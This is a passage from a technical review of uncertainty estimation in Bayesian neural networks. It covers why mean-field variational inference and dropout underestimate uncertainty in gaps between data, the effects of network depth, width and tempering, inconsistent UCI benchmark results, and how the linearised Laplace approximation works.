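The theorem concerns the family of distributions, so it holds for every method that gives the weights independent Gaussians, whatever its training objective. Foong and colleagues list probabilistic backpropagation, the diagonal Laplace approximation and functional variational BNNs among these methods. They also tested both families without an ELBO, by fitting a GP to two separated clusters in one dimension and training mean-field and dropout networks with 50 hidden units directly to match the GP's variance. Both kinds of network had too little variance near the origin and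 too much away from it, and the dropout variance was almost constant.

### Gaps away from the origin

Theorem 1 gives no bound for a segment that meets neither condition, and the inequality can fail there. One example is a single unit, ReLU(2 − ux), whose input weight u has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Uncertainty about u has a larger effect on the output as x increases from 0, until the unit switches off near x = 2. The standard deviation of the output is 0.02 at x = 0.2, 0.16 at x = 1.8 and less than 0.01 at x = 3. So a mean-field network can have low uncertainty at 0.2 and 3 and much higher uncertainty between them. The same method cannot raise the uncertainty in the middle of a gap centred on the origin, because input weights have no effect at x = 0. Many users shift their inputs to have mean zero before training, which tends to put a central gap where MFVI is most restricted.

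Foong and colleagues tested in five dimensions whether training finds such distributions. They placed two clusters at random on a sphere of radius √5 around the origin and drew the targets from the limiting GP, so the prior was correct by construction. The segment between two such clusters generally misses the origin, so Theorem 1 does not apply to MFVI there, though Theorem 2 still applies to dropout. The limiting GP became less certain between the clusters. MFVI and dropout did not, and were often more confident there than at the data. These results suggest that the failure extends beyond the segments covered by Theorem 1, though the paper shows only a few random data sets. Networks with three hidden layers, which neither theorem covers, gave similar results.

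Theorem 1 extends from lines to regions, but the bounds become weaker. In two dimensions, if a rectangle is centred on the origin and has sides parallel to the axes, the variance at any point inside it is at most the sum of the variances at its four corners. In D dimensions, a box has 2ᴰ corners, so with 14 inputs the sum has 16,384 terms and limits the variance very little.

### Other activations and dropped inputs

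The proof of Theorem 2 uses only one property of the ReLU, that its square is convex. The theorem therefore also holds for the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. It does not hold for tanh, whose square levels off at 1, but tanh networks can have the same problem. In the workshop paper, a tanh network trained with MFVI on two clusters from a sine wave had error bars of similar width at the data and in the gap, while the uncertainty from HMC was greater in the gap.

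Radial basis functions are a more promising exception. Each unit responds only to inputs near its centre, so the outgoing weight of a unit centred in the gap can vary without affecting the fit at the data. Independent weights are therefore enough to raise the variance there. The workshop paper mentions an earlier example by Duvenaud and Adams in which MFVI with these units appeared to show in-between uncertainty.

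If dropout also removes inputs, the variance need not be convex, but Foong and colleagues proved a weaker limit. For any set of points that surrounds the origin, the variance at the origin cannot exceed the largest variance among those points. Dropping inputs also constrains the mean predictions of a network with a single input. The input is dropped in a share p of passes, and in those passes the output does not depend on x. If the standard deviation is below ε at two inputs, the mean predictions there can therefore differ by at most 2ε√(2/p), whatever the number of layers. For p = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this limit is about 1.3, so the network cannot fit two points whose values differ by more than that and have a standard deviation below 0.1 at both.

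### Restoring the correlations

The need for correlations was known long before these theorems. According to Foong and colleagues, MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, noted that error bars grew away from the data only if the Gaussian approximation had a full covariance matrix, but did not explain why in detail. MacKay used the Laplace approximation, which centres a Gaussian on the most probable weights, with a covariance set by the curvature of the log posterior there.

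The workshop paper compared two full-covariance methods on the sine-wave data. With variational inference using a full covariance matrix, predictions were more uncertain in the gap, as they should be, but slightly underconfident at the data. The linearised Laplace approximation did better, with confident predictions at the data and wider error bars in the gap. It replaces the network with a linear function of the weights near their most probable values, which turns prediction into Bayesian linear regression.

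Correlations alone were not enough. Drawing weights from the same Laplace Gaussian and using them in the original, unlinearised network gave predictions that fitted the data so badly that the error bars filled the whole plot. The linearised method also had trouble with ReLU networks, because their gradients jump at each kink, so the error bars do too.

Full covariances also require much more computation as the network grows. The network in this test has 151 weights and biases, and a full covariance matrix adds 11,325 covariances to their variances. Inverting the matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation by writing each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices and giving the entries of those matrices independent distributions. Weights that share an entry are then correlated. The bump is a simple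 case, since its three output weights are one random number z multiplied by the constants 1, −2 and 1. Theorem 2 therefore does not restrict this family in the same way, though training would still have to find such a solution.

More exact computation within the mean-field family does not help. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) derives the exact predictive distribution of a mean-field ReLU layer without random sampling. But the paper describes the lack of correlations as its greatest limitation, and correlations as crucial for uncertainty away from the data.

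Another possible remedy is to rescale the approximate posterior. Odgers and colleagues proved that, in Bayesian linear regression, the ratio of MFVI's variance to the exact variance averages 1 over the principal directions of the exact posterior, so if MFVI's variance is too small in some directions, it is too large in others. Raising the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature, multiplies MFVI's variance by T in every direction. In the earlier example with two weights, correcting the variance would take a temperature of 0.52 along the data and 11 at right angles to the data, so no single temperature can correct both. A network behaves similarly in the two-cluster test.

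### Tests with gaps and holes since 2025

Two later papers ran similar tests. One of them, *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025), compared dropout with a squared-exponential GP and a BNN sampled by a form of HMC. The training data were 15, 50 or 150 points from a sine wave plus a quadratic curve, with no inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. The predictive uncertainty of the GP and the sampled BNN increased in the gap and beyond the data. The dropout network, with a rate of 0.15, had nearly the same variance everywhere. On a two-dimensional surface with a circular hole in the data, its variance was again constant, although its errors in the hole were large.

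The dropout network had two hidden layers, so Theorem 2 does not explain the result. The comparison is also less controlled than the one by Foong and colleagues, because the dropout network used ReLUs, the sampled BNN used tanh, and the GP was not the limit of either network. The result still shows that the problem can appear at a dropout rate above 0.05.

Djupskås and colleagues partly remedied the problem by training several dropout networks from different random starting points and combining their predictions. The networks disagreed more in the gap, so the combined error bars widened there and looked more like those of the GP. However, much of the appeal of dropout is that it needs only one trained network, and this approach gives that up.

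Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, used inputs in a ring between 1.3 and 2.45 from the origin, and defined the hole as the region within 1 of the origin. Vashishtha measured epistemic uncertainty as the information, in nats, that an observation would give about which of ten sampled networks is right. This measure is zero where the networks make the same prediction.

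| Method | Uncertainty in the hole | Uncertainty in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| MFVI | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Vashishtha's method | 1.41 | 0.18 |

MFVI was slightly more confident in the hole than at the data, as in the two-cluster test. Every line through the centre of the hole meets the ring on both sides, so Theorem 1 is most restrictive for this arrangement. Dropout did better here than in the other tests, with twice as much uncertainty in the hole as around it. A convex variance could hardly produce that difference, so the dropout network presumably had more than one hidden layer or applied dropout to its inputs.

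Vashishtha's own method trains each network on randomly reweighted data plus 50 invented observations. The inputs of these observations are spread evenly over the whole square, including the hole, and their targets are random with a standard deviation of 1.5. The networks' predictions differ in the hole because each network was fitted to different invented values there. The width of the error bars therefore depends on the standard deviation chosen for those values, much as a GP's depends on its kernel. Without HMC or another near-exact reference, the test cannot show whether 1.41 nats is closer to the right answer than 0.54.

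## Deeper and wider networks

The theorems about mean-field and dropout networks cover networks with a single hidden layer, but most networks in use are deeper, and many are much wider than 50 units. A larger network could restore the missing uncertainty only if it can represent good error bars and training finds them.

### What a second hidden layer adds

Foong and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that a wide enough ReLU network with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous predictive mean g(x) and any continuous, non-negative predictive variance h(x) at the same time. The approximation can be as close as desired everywhere in a closed and bounded region of inputs. This holds for both independent Gaussian weights and dropout.

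For Gaussian weights, the construction needs only two units in the second hidden layer:

1. Give all the weights and biases below these two units almost no variance, so that each unit computes an essentially fixed function of x. With a wide enough first layer, that function can approximate any continuous function.
2. Let the first unit compute g(x), shifted up by a constant so that it is never negative. Its outgoing weight is almost exactly 1, and the output bias removes the shift.
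3. Let the second unit compute √h(x), and give its outgoing weight mean 0 and variance 1.

The output is then close to g(x) + z√h(x), where z is a standard normal variable, so its mean is g(x) and its variance is h(x).

The earlier triangular bump shows why the extra layer helps. With one hidden layer, three random output weights had to stay in the ratio 1 : −2 : 1, which independent weights cannot do. With two hidden layers, fixed weights build the bump in the second layer and one random weight scales it, so the weights do not need to be correlated.

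Dropout cannot hold any single weight constant, because it may drop any unit. The construction therefore uses many copies of the first unit, whose average hardly varies, and two copies of the second unit, with outgoing weights of equal size and opposite sign. These two copies cancel unless dropout removes exactly one of them.

Theorem 3 concerns the mean and variance at each input separately. In the Gaussian construction, a single random number z controls the deviation from the mean everywhere, so the deviations of all sampled functions have the same shape. An exact posterior would normally contain functions of many shapes. More importantly, the theorem does not show that maximising the ELBO leads to such a network.

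### Added depth on the two-cluster data

Foong and colleagues tested this on the two-cluster data, using networks with one to ten hidden layers of 50 units each. Along the line joining the clusters, they again divided the limiting GP's standard deviation by each approximation's, and called the result the overconfidence ratio.

They used a smaller prior variance for the weights in deeper networks to keep the function's prior standard deviation at the clusters between 10 and 15. Before division by the number of inputs to each layer, this variance fell from 16 with one hidden layer to about 2.7 with ten.

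In deeper networks, MFVI and dropout were still often about ten times overconfident in the gap. With two hidden layers, HMC again agreed closely with the limiting GP, this time using a million samples. For networks deeper than that, the GP was the only reference, and a ten-layer network of width 50 may differ from its infinite-width limit more than a shallow one does.

With the narrower prior (a variance of 2 at every depth), the underconfidence at the data became worse as depth increased.

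### Starting from good error bars

To test whether the optimiser had simply never come near a good solution, Foong and colleagues started it from one. They drew data from the limiting GP, so that the model was correct, and used networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. The training then had three stages:

1. For 50,000 steps, they fitted the network's mean and variance directly to those of the GP posterior, which had wide error bars in the gap.
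2. They replaced this objective with the variational one in steps of a tenth, training for 10,000 steps at each mixture.
3. They trained for another 100,000 steps on the variational objective alone.

Both MFVI and dropout again lost the uncertainty in the gap. Foong and colleagues conclude that the objective is at least partly responsible. The experiment cannot rule out a better optimum elsewhere with good error bars, but training clearly moved both methods away from the good error bars they started with.

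The KL term is a likely reason. The construction in Theorem 3 needs many weights with almost no variance. Reducing one weight's standard deviation to a hundredth of its prior value adds about 4.1 to the KL term, so doing this for all 2,500 weights between two layers of 50 units adds about 10,000. Variance in the gap does not directly increase the data term, so a solution that fits the observations equally well with fewer low-variance weights has a higher ELBO.

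### The case for depth

In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue that depth makes the mean-field assumption largely harmless. They start from linear networks, where the weight matrices of successive layers multiply into a single matrix. Even if all the weights are independent, entries of the product that depend on the same weight can be correlated. With three layers of weights, any two entries can be correlated.

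Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that depth can produce every possible correlation. A full covariance matrix for a 50 × 50 weight matrix has about 3.1 million distinct entries, whereas three mean-field layers of that size have 15,000 parameters in total. The three layers can still reproduce one popular family of structured covariances exactly. They also extend part of the argument to networks with piecewise-linear activations, in regions of input space where the sampled networks are all linear.

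They also prove a stronger version of Theorem 3, in which a wide enough network with two hidden layers can approximate the whole predictive density at each input, not just its mean and variance. They acknowledge that such a solution may have a very low ELBO, so variational inference might not find it.

Their most direct evidence comes from HMC on a classification task with two interlocking half-moons. They varied the depth from one to ten hidden layers while keeping the number of weights near 1,000. They then fitted two Gaussians to one mode of the sampled weights, one with a full covariance matrix and one without correlations. Leaving out the correlations made the fit much worse in shallow networks but hardly worse in deep ones.

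This result has two weaknesses. Every HMC chain started at an MFVI solution, which could favour modes where the mean-field assumption does little harm. The deepest ReLU networks also fitted poorly, with test accuracy falling from 99.1% at one hidden layer to 74.6% at ten.

Farquhar and colleagues compared published results on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, for SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights collected during training. Without correlations between weights, SWAG's accuracy was the same on one network and 0.9 percentage points higher on another. But its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was about twice as large on both (0.046 against 0.020, and 0.057 against 0.028). They consider these differences in calibration marginal, but for a study of uncertainty the differences are arguably more important than the accuracies.

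### Which test is relevant to a gap

The two groups' theorems are compatible, and Farquhar and colleagues agree that MFVI does not perform particularly well on small regression tasks. The groups disagree mostly about how to judge an approximation. Farquhar and colleagues judge it by its performance on classification benchmarks and by how well a mean-field Gaussian fits the sampled weights. Foong and colleagues compare the variance of the predicted function with that of a near-exact posterior under the same prior.

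Accuracy and calibration on ordinary test images do not measure uncertainty in a region without data, because those images resemble the training images. Accuracy also depends only on which class gets the highest score. A good fit to one mode of the weight posterior is weak evidence about uncertainty in a gap between data points, because much of that uncertainty can come from differences between modes. For regression with such gaps, the relevant criterion is variance in function space, but Foong and colleagues can apply it only to small problems, where a near-exact reference is available.

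Farquhar and colleagues did run one test of this kind. They placed 750 points on each side of a gap in a sine curve and trained mean-field networks with layers of 100 units. The network with one hidden layer showed no extra uncertainty in the gap, while the one with three hidden layers showed some, though less than HMC gave.

They obtained this result in a single run, after trying temperatures (which change the balance between prior and data) from 0.1 to 100 and choosing 65. Foong and colleagues did not use tempering. The experiment shows that training can find a deep mean-field network with some in-between uncertainty, but not that training with the ordinary ELBO would find one.

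### Very wide networks return to the prior

Both existence proofs may require very wide layers, and width causes another problem for MFVI. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that, under certain conditions, the best mean-field approximation converges to the prior as the width grows. The exact posterior, under the same conditions, converges to the posterior of the limiting GP, which does fit the data.

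Their theorem holds for fully connected networks of any fixed depth and any fixed data set, with these conditions:

- The noise is Gaussian with constant variance.
- The prior is scaled so that the function keeps a reasonable size as the width grows.
- The activation φ is odd, meaning φ(−a) = −φ(a), and its slope is bounded. Tanh qualifies, as does the sigmoid after subtracting a constant, but the ReLU does not.

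The output bias can still learn the overall average of the data. Everything else about the predictive distribution returns to the prior.

A linear network with one input shows the mechanism. Let

f(x) = (a₁b₁ + … + a_M b_M) x,

where M is the width, each input weight a has prior variance 1 and each output weight b has prior variance 1/M. The prior variance of the slope is then 1 at every width.

If the weights are independent, the mean slope can move away from zero only if a and b both have non-zero means in at least one unit. Means of a and b in one unit add (a² + Mb²)/2, which is at least √M |ab|, to the KL term. A mean slope of 1 therefore adds at least 10 to the KL term at a width of 100, and at least 1,000 at a width of a million.

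Correlated weights can produce the same slope with a much smaller increase in the KL term. If a and b have a correlation of 1/√M in every unit, each product has a mean of 1/M, and the M products add up to a mean slope of 1. For large M, these correlations add only about 0.5 to the KL term in total, whatever the width. They allow the exact posterior to fit the data while each weight keeps almost its prior distribution.

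An improvement in the data term can offset only a limited increase in the KL term. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, derived the width above which MFVI sets all the weight means in such a linear network to exactly zero. With ten observations, inputs with a mean square of 1 and a least-squares slope of 1, this threshold is 100 for a noise standard deviation of 1 and a million for a noise standard deviation of 0.1.

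For nonlinear networks, the proof by Coker and colleagues has three steps:

1. The best approximation has an ELBO at least as high as the prior's, so its KL term cannot exceed the improvement in the data term. That improvement has an upper limit that does not depend on the width.
2. A bounded KL term limits the total size of the weight means. With an odd activation, the hidden units average zero under the prior, so both layers must shift to change the mean prediction. The limit on that change shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, and a similar limit applies to the variance.
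3. The predictions at the data therefore approach those of the prior, and the improvement in the data term disappears. Any remaining KL term would make the ELBO lower than the prior's, so it must go to zero as well.

Coker and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on two observations, with values −1 and 1. Above a width of about 1,000, the mean prediction was within roughly 0.01 of zero everywhere on their grid. On several real and synthetic data sets, the RMSE of tanh networks rose with width. The theoretical bounds are much looser than these results and loosen further with depth, so they don't show at what width a typical deep network would fail.

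This error is the opposite of overconfidence in a gap. A network that has returned to its prior predicts roughly the same value everywhere, with wide error bars even at the observations. Its error bars in the gap are also wide, so someone who checked only the gap could mistake it for a good approximation. This error is consistent with Theorem 1, which limits the variance in the gap only relative to the variance at the gap's ends.

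### Why ReLU networks are different

ReLU units have a positive average output under the prior, so MFVI can change its mean prediction with little increase in the KL term. In a network with M hidden units, shifting every output weight by 1/√M of its prior standard deviation adds only 0.5 to the KL term, whatever the width. The mean prediction then becomes the average output of a hidden unit, which for one input and unit prior variances is √((1 + x²)/2π), a shallow U-shaped curve. Coker and colleagues used this effect to prove that, for any activation that is not odd, some data sets prevent a complete return to the prior.

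Data with a different shape may not benefit. On the two observations at −1 and 1, a ReLU network with about four million hidden units still closely resembled its prior. Coker and colleagues found that ReLU networks did not consistently return to the prior on the other data sets, but fit the data worse as their width increased.

### Giving the data more weight

A common remedy is to multiply the KL term by a temperature T below 1. Zhang and Randrianarisoa asked how quickly T must fall as the width M grows, using linear networks with one hidden layer. Their simulation had 40 observations, two inputs and widths up to 2²⁸. The table gives the limits that their theorem predicts for the function at one test point:

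| How T changes with width | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Falls more slowly than 1/√M | 0 | 0.50 (prior value) |
| Proportional to 1/√M, with the best constant for the mean | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| Falls faster than 1/√M but more slowly than 1/M | 2.05 | 0.50 |
| Proportional to 1/M, with the best constant for the variance | 2.05 | 0.25 |
| Falls faster than 1/M | 2.05 | 0 |
| Exact posterior of the limiting GP | 1.03 | 0.25 |

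Tempering changes the mean before it changes the variance. By the time the variance is correct, the mean has become the ordinary least-squares prediction, which does not depend on the prior, so no schedule of this form gives both the correct mean and the correct variance.

*Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (2025) proposed multiplying the data term by the number of parameters divided by the number of observations. It studied regression with fixed random features, where a variational approximation keeps the right mean but its variance returns to the prior variance as features are added. The reweighting prevents that return. Zhang and Randrianarisoa show that in the linear network, where both layers are random, the reweighting gives the least-squares mean, but the variance is too large if there are enough observations.

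### Variational networks at scale since 2025

Wide mean-field networks do not always return to their priors. Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, trained mean-field versions of a 20-layer image classifier at up to 32 times its usual width. Averaging predictions over sampled weights gave nearly the same accuracy as using the mean weights, so these networks had not returned to their priors. The theorem by Coker and colleagues does not cover them for several reasons, including their classification task, their activations and a prior variance that stayed at 0.01 at every width. Training may also stop short of the optimum that the theorem describes.

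Mean-field inference can also compete with ordinary training on computing time. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) uses IVON, an optimiser that learns a variance for each weight. It reports that IVON matches the accuracy of the standard optimiser AdamW and gives better uncertainty estimates, with nearly the same amount of computation. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) also uses IVON, in place of Adam, an optimiser similar to AdamW. Comparisons with ordinary training can show whether modelling some uncertainty is better than modelling none, but they can't show how close the result is to the exact posterior.

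*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared network designs and found that MFVI with ReLUs gave a good balance of accuracy, uncertainty and computing time, particularly in wider networks. HMC's intervals for the underlying signal were too narrow. If HMC had converged, the prior and the model caused the narrow intervals, and MFVI's wider ones were better for prediction even though MFVI was a worse approximation to the posterior. The paper recommends sigmoid activations with MFVI only in networks of limited width, citing the result by Coker and colleagues.

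Restoring only some of the correlations between weights may be enough to capture the added uncertainty in a gap between training data. *Martingale Posterior Neural Networks for Fast Sequential Decision Making* (2025) compared two methods that approximate the covariance between weights with a low-rank matrix, which captures only a few directions of correlation. The method that kept the full covariance for the last layer showed reasonable in-between uncertainty at a much lower rank than the other. This agrees with the earlier experiment in which exact Bayesian regression on the last layer alone widened the error bars between two clusters.

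## Standard regression benchmarks with the middle of the data held out

Most papers on BNN regression use a standard suite of nine data sets, mostly from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) machine-learning repository. The tasks include predicting house prices (Boston), the strength of concrete (Concrete), the heating load of buildings (Energy), the output of a power plant (Power) and the wear of a ship's gas turbine (Naval). The usual protocol is to hold out a random tenth of the rows, train on the rest and repeat this with new random splits, so most test points lie among the training points rather than in a gap.

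### Rankings that change with the data set

Ma and colleagues ran these tests with networks of two hidden layers of ten units, repeating most of them ten times. They fitted exact GPs only to the smaller data sets. The table gives the NLL:

| Data set | MFVI | Dropout | Sparse GP | Exact GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 1.11 | 1.22 | 2.29 | 0.10 |
| Boston | 2.76 | 2.63 | 2.63 | 2.46 |
| Energy | 2.17 | 1.13 | 2.31 | 0.57 |
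| Concrete | 3.28 | 3.23 | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| Red wine | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| Kin8nm | −0.81 | −0.83 | −0.76 | – |
| Power | 2.83 | 2.88 | 2.82 | – |
| Naval | −2.80 | −2.80 | −7.81 | – |
| Protein | 3.00 | 2.99 | 3.01 | – |

The sparse GP was by far the best method on Naval and the worst on Energy and Yacht. On Energy its RMSE was 2.39, against 0.45 for the exact GP. With constant error bars, the lowest possible NLL at an RMSE of 2.39 is 2.29, and the sparse GP scored 2.31. Its error bars were therefore about the right size for its errors, but its predictions were poor. This is consistent with the sparse approximation having treated much of the signal as noise, as it did on the solar record.

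On Naval, the target runs from 0.95 to 1 in equal steps, with a standard deviation of 0.0147. Always predicting the mean with that standard deviation gives an NLL of −2.80, so MFVI's score suggests that its network learned nothing from the inputs. MFVI can do better, since Foong and colleagues used it with one hidden layer of 50 units to reach −6.04 on random splits.

The exact GP's negative log-likelihood of 0.26 on red wine looks too good. Its RMSE was 0.62, and the best possible score at that RMSE with constant error bars is 0.94. The wine data contain many duplicate rows, so a random split puts copies of training rows in the test set. A GP with very little noise would predict those copies correctly and with extreme confidence, which may explain the score.

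### One method, two very different scores

In October 2026, Ortega and colleagues published results for the same data sets and network size, using five random splits. MFVI's NLL on Boston was 2.76, as before. VIP, which had the best average rank in the original tests, scored 4245, with a standard deviation of 2526 across the five runs.

| Data set | Observations | VIP, original tests | VIP, 2026 tests |
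|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | −0.02 | 96.61 |
| Boston | 506 | 2.45 | 4245.41 |
| Energy | 768 | 0.60 | 2.48 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 3.02 | 4.80 |
| Red wine | 1,588 | 0.97 | 3.16 |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | −1.12 | −1.09 |
| Power | 9,568 | 2.92 | 2.74 |
| Naval | 11,934 | −5.62 | −6.78 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 2.87 | 2.89 |

VIP did much worse on the five smallest data sets and about as well or better on the four largest, which suggests overfitting. On Boston, which has 13 inputs, a network of this size has 261 weights and biases. If VIP tunes a prior mean and variance for each, as in the original tests, it fits 522 prior parameters to fewer than 506 house prices. Its RMSE on Boston also rose, from 2.88 to 6.49. If the error bars were constant, an NLL of 4245 at that RMSE would mean a predicted standard deviation of about 0.07. Prices are in thousands of dollars, so the predicted standard deviation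 would be about $70, compared with an RMSE of $6,490.

Differences in protocol could have turned mild overfitting into this result. Ma and colleagues chose VIP's noise variance on validation data, where overfitting shows up as large errors. Ortega and colleagues give an objective for their own method that fits the noise variance to the training data, so the variance shrinks as the fit gets closer. Ma and colleagues also added a constant to VIP's kernel, which limits how narrow the error bars can get. Ortega and colleagues' description of VIP does not include this constant.

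The training objective may have differed too. For these data sets, Ma and colleagues replaced each data term of the ELBO by

(1/α) log E_q[p(y | x, θ)^α], with α = 0.5.

As α goes to zero, this becomes the usual average log density. If the function's value has mean m and variance v, the squared error in the new term is divided by 2(σ² + αv) instead of 2σ². A larger v reduces the penalty for a large error, so training favors keeping some epistemic uncertainty. Finally, a tenth of Boston is only about 50 houses, and one very large error can dominate their average.

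Smaller discrepancies are common. MFVI's NLL on Energy is 2.17 in the tests by Ma and colleagues, 0.94 in those by Ortega and colleagues, 0.75 in those by Foong and colleagues, and 1.22 in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026). This range is wider than the gaps between most methods within a single paper. Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, found that replacing tuned training settings with plausible defaults significantly worsened the NLL of each of their two-layer models on at least one data set. RMSE changed less.

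*Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) warns that its UCI results are not directly comparable with those in other publications, because the splits differ. Papers can also use the ± sign differently. Ortega and colleagues give standard deviations across runs, while Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues give standard errors, which for five runs would be less than half as large.

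Comparisons within one paper are safer, but they still show no overall winner. In the 2026 tests by Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, a squared-exponential GP had a better NLL than MFVI on Energy (0.66 against 1.22) and Wine (0.97 against 1.05). MFVI was better on Boston (2.54 against 2.84), Concrete (2.99 against 3.24) and Power (2.77 against 2.89).

### Holding out the middle third

Foong and colleagues designed another way to split the same data in their workshop paper. They sort the rows by one input, hold out the middle third as the test set and train on the two outer thirds. They repeat this for every input, so Energy, with eight inputs, has eight gap splits, and Naval has 16.

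The table compares five methods on networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units. Foong and colleagues reported log-likelihoods, shown here as NLL.

| Method | Energy, random | Energy, gap | Naval, random | Naval, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 1.12 | 104.5 | −5.48 | 260.3 |
| MFVI | 0.82 | 100.2 | −5.79 | 385.3 |
| Variational inference, full covariance | 1.76 | 9.2 | −3.37 | −2.2 |
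| Laplace, sampled weights | 2.77 | 14.1 | −3.19 | −2.2 |
| Laplace, linearised | 0.82 | 6.5 | −6.40 | 15.7 |

MFVI and the linearised Laplace approximation score the same on random splits of Energy, but on the gap splits MFVI is more than 90 nats worse and hardly better than a network with no epistemic uncertainty. Other versions of MFVI also failed. On the Naval gap splits, its NLL was 1,962 with one hidden ReLU layer, 1,119 with two, and 206 with two tanh layers.

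On the other seven data sets, the choice of method made little difference. For example, MFVI and linearised Laplace scored 2.88 and 2.89 on the gaps in Power, and 3.64 and 3.53 on those in Concrete. The largest difference was on Yacht, where they scored 1.77 and 1.33.

RMSE helps explain why only two data sets caused such failures. Foong and colleagues did not report it, but *FineMorphs* (2023) gives it for several networks on gap splits. MFVI is not among them, so the next table uses point estimates, with random-split figures from Ortega and colleagues. The ratios are rough because the networks differ in size.

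| Data set | RMSE, random splits | RMSE, gap splits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 3.94 | 4.24 | 1.1 |
| Kin8nm | 0.082 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| Concrete | 5.45 | 7.79 | 1.4 |
| Energy | 0.52 | 2.83 | 5.4 |
| Naval | 0.0004 | 0.02 | about 50 |

In the Power and Kin8nm gaps, errors are about as large as elsewhere, so a model's NLL increases little if its error bars don't widen there. In the Naval gaps, errors are about 50 times larger than on random splits. MFVI's NLL of −5.79 on random splits corresponds to error bars of about 0.0007. If the error bars stay that wide in a gap where the typical error is 0.02, the squared-error term in the NLL is about 365, close to the total NLL of 385 that Foong and colleagues found.

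By the same arithmetic, linearised Laplace did worse on the Naval and Energy gap splits than a baseline that always predicts the overall mean and standard deviation. The baseline would score roughly −2.8 on Naval and 3.7 on Energy, compared with 15.7 and 6.5 for linearised Laplace. The method was still overconfident in these gaps, though far less so than MFVI. Foong and colleagues call it the only method that did well on the standard splits and avoided catastrophic results on the gap splits. Full-covariance variational inference and sampled Laplace came closer to the baseline on Naval, but they fitted the data much worse on random splits.

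The averages also hide large differences between splits. MFVI's 100.2 on Energy has a standard error of 59, about what would result if only two or three of the eight splits had failed badly. Some splits may contain no real gap. For example, building height in Energy takes only two values, and removing the middle third leaves both in the training set. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) notes that a gap along an input with no influence on the target need not increase uncertainty, so it makes gaps only along inputs strongly correlated with the target, such as the amount of cement in Concrete.

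### How the linearised Laplace approximation works

The method starts from an ordinary trained network and adds error bars afterwards:

1. Train the network to find the most probable weights θ*.
2. For each training input xₙ, compute the gradient g(xₙ) of the network's output with respect to all the weights, at θ*.
3. Approximate the posterior by a Gaussian centred on θ*, with covariance Σ = (P + (1/σ²) Σₙ g(xₙ)g(xₙ)ᵀ)⁻¹. Here P is a diagonal matrix with one over each weight's prior variance.
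4. Replace the network by the linear function f(x) ≈ f_θ*(x) + g(x)ᵀ(θ − θ*).

The prediction at x is then Gaussian. Its mean is the trained network's own output, and its epistemic variance is g(x)ᵀΣg(x).

The covariance in step 3 comes from the curvature of the log posterior. The exact curvature includes second derivatives of the network, multiplied by its errors on the training data. Foong and colleagues use the Gauss–Newton approximation, which drops these terms and so needs only first derivatives.

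This model is a GP. Under the prior, the linear function in step 4 has covariance

k(x, x′) = g(x)ᵀP⁻¹g(x′)

between its values at x and x′. Two inputs are strongly correlated if the same changes of weights affect both outputs. A standard matrix identity (Woodbury's) then turns g(x₀)ᵀΣg(x₀) into the earlier formula for a GP's posterior variance, with this k as the kernel. With equal prior variances, k is the neural tangent kernel of the trained network, up to a scale. Unlike the squared-exponential kernel, it has no length-scale to set, because the trained weights determine its shape.

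The earlier example of a bump made from three ReLUs shows why the error bars widen in a gap. The kinks are fixed at −1, 0 and 1, each of the three output weights has prior variance 1, and the function is observed at −1, 1 and 2 with noise variance 0.01. The gradients with respect to the output weights are the outputs of the three units, which are (0, 0, 0) at −1, (2, 1, 0) at 1 and (3, 2, 1) at 2. Changing the weights in the ratio 1 : −2 : 1 leaves all three predictions unchanged, so the data do not constrain this direction and Σ keeps the full prior variance along it. The same change does alter the prediction in the gap at x = 0, where the gradient is (1, 0, 0), so the variance there is 0.17, compared with 0.01 at x = 1.

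MFVI has to give each weight its own variance, which in this linear model is the reciprocal of the matching diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹. The first weight's variance is 1/1,301, so the predictive variance at x = 0 falls to 0.0008.

Linearising the network greatly improved the results, even though it seems to add a second approximation. On random splits of Naval, Foong and colleagues obtained an NLL of −3.19 when they sampled weights for the original network and −6.40 when they used the linear one. *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026) explains that this happens because the Gauss–Newton covariance is the posterior covariance of the linearised model. A large step along an unconstrained direction preserves the linear model's fit to the data but can ruin the original network's.

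*Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) describes the approximation as a local estimate around one trained solution. Other solutions may fit the data equally well but predict different values in the gap, and the error bars leave out this disagreement. This could partly explain the remaining overconfidence on Naval.

### Cost and cheaper versions

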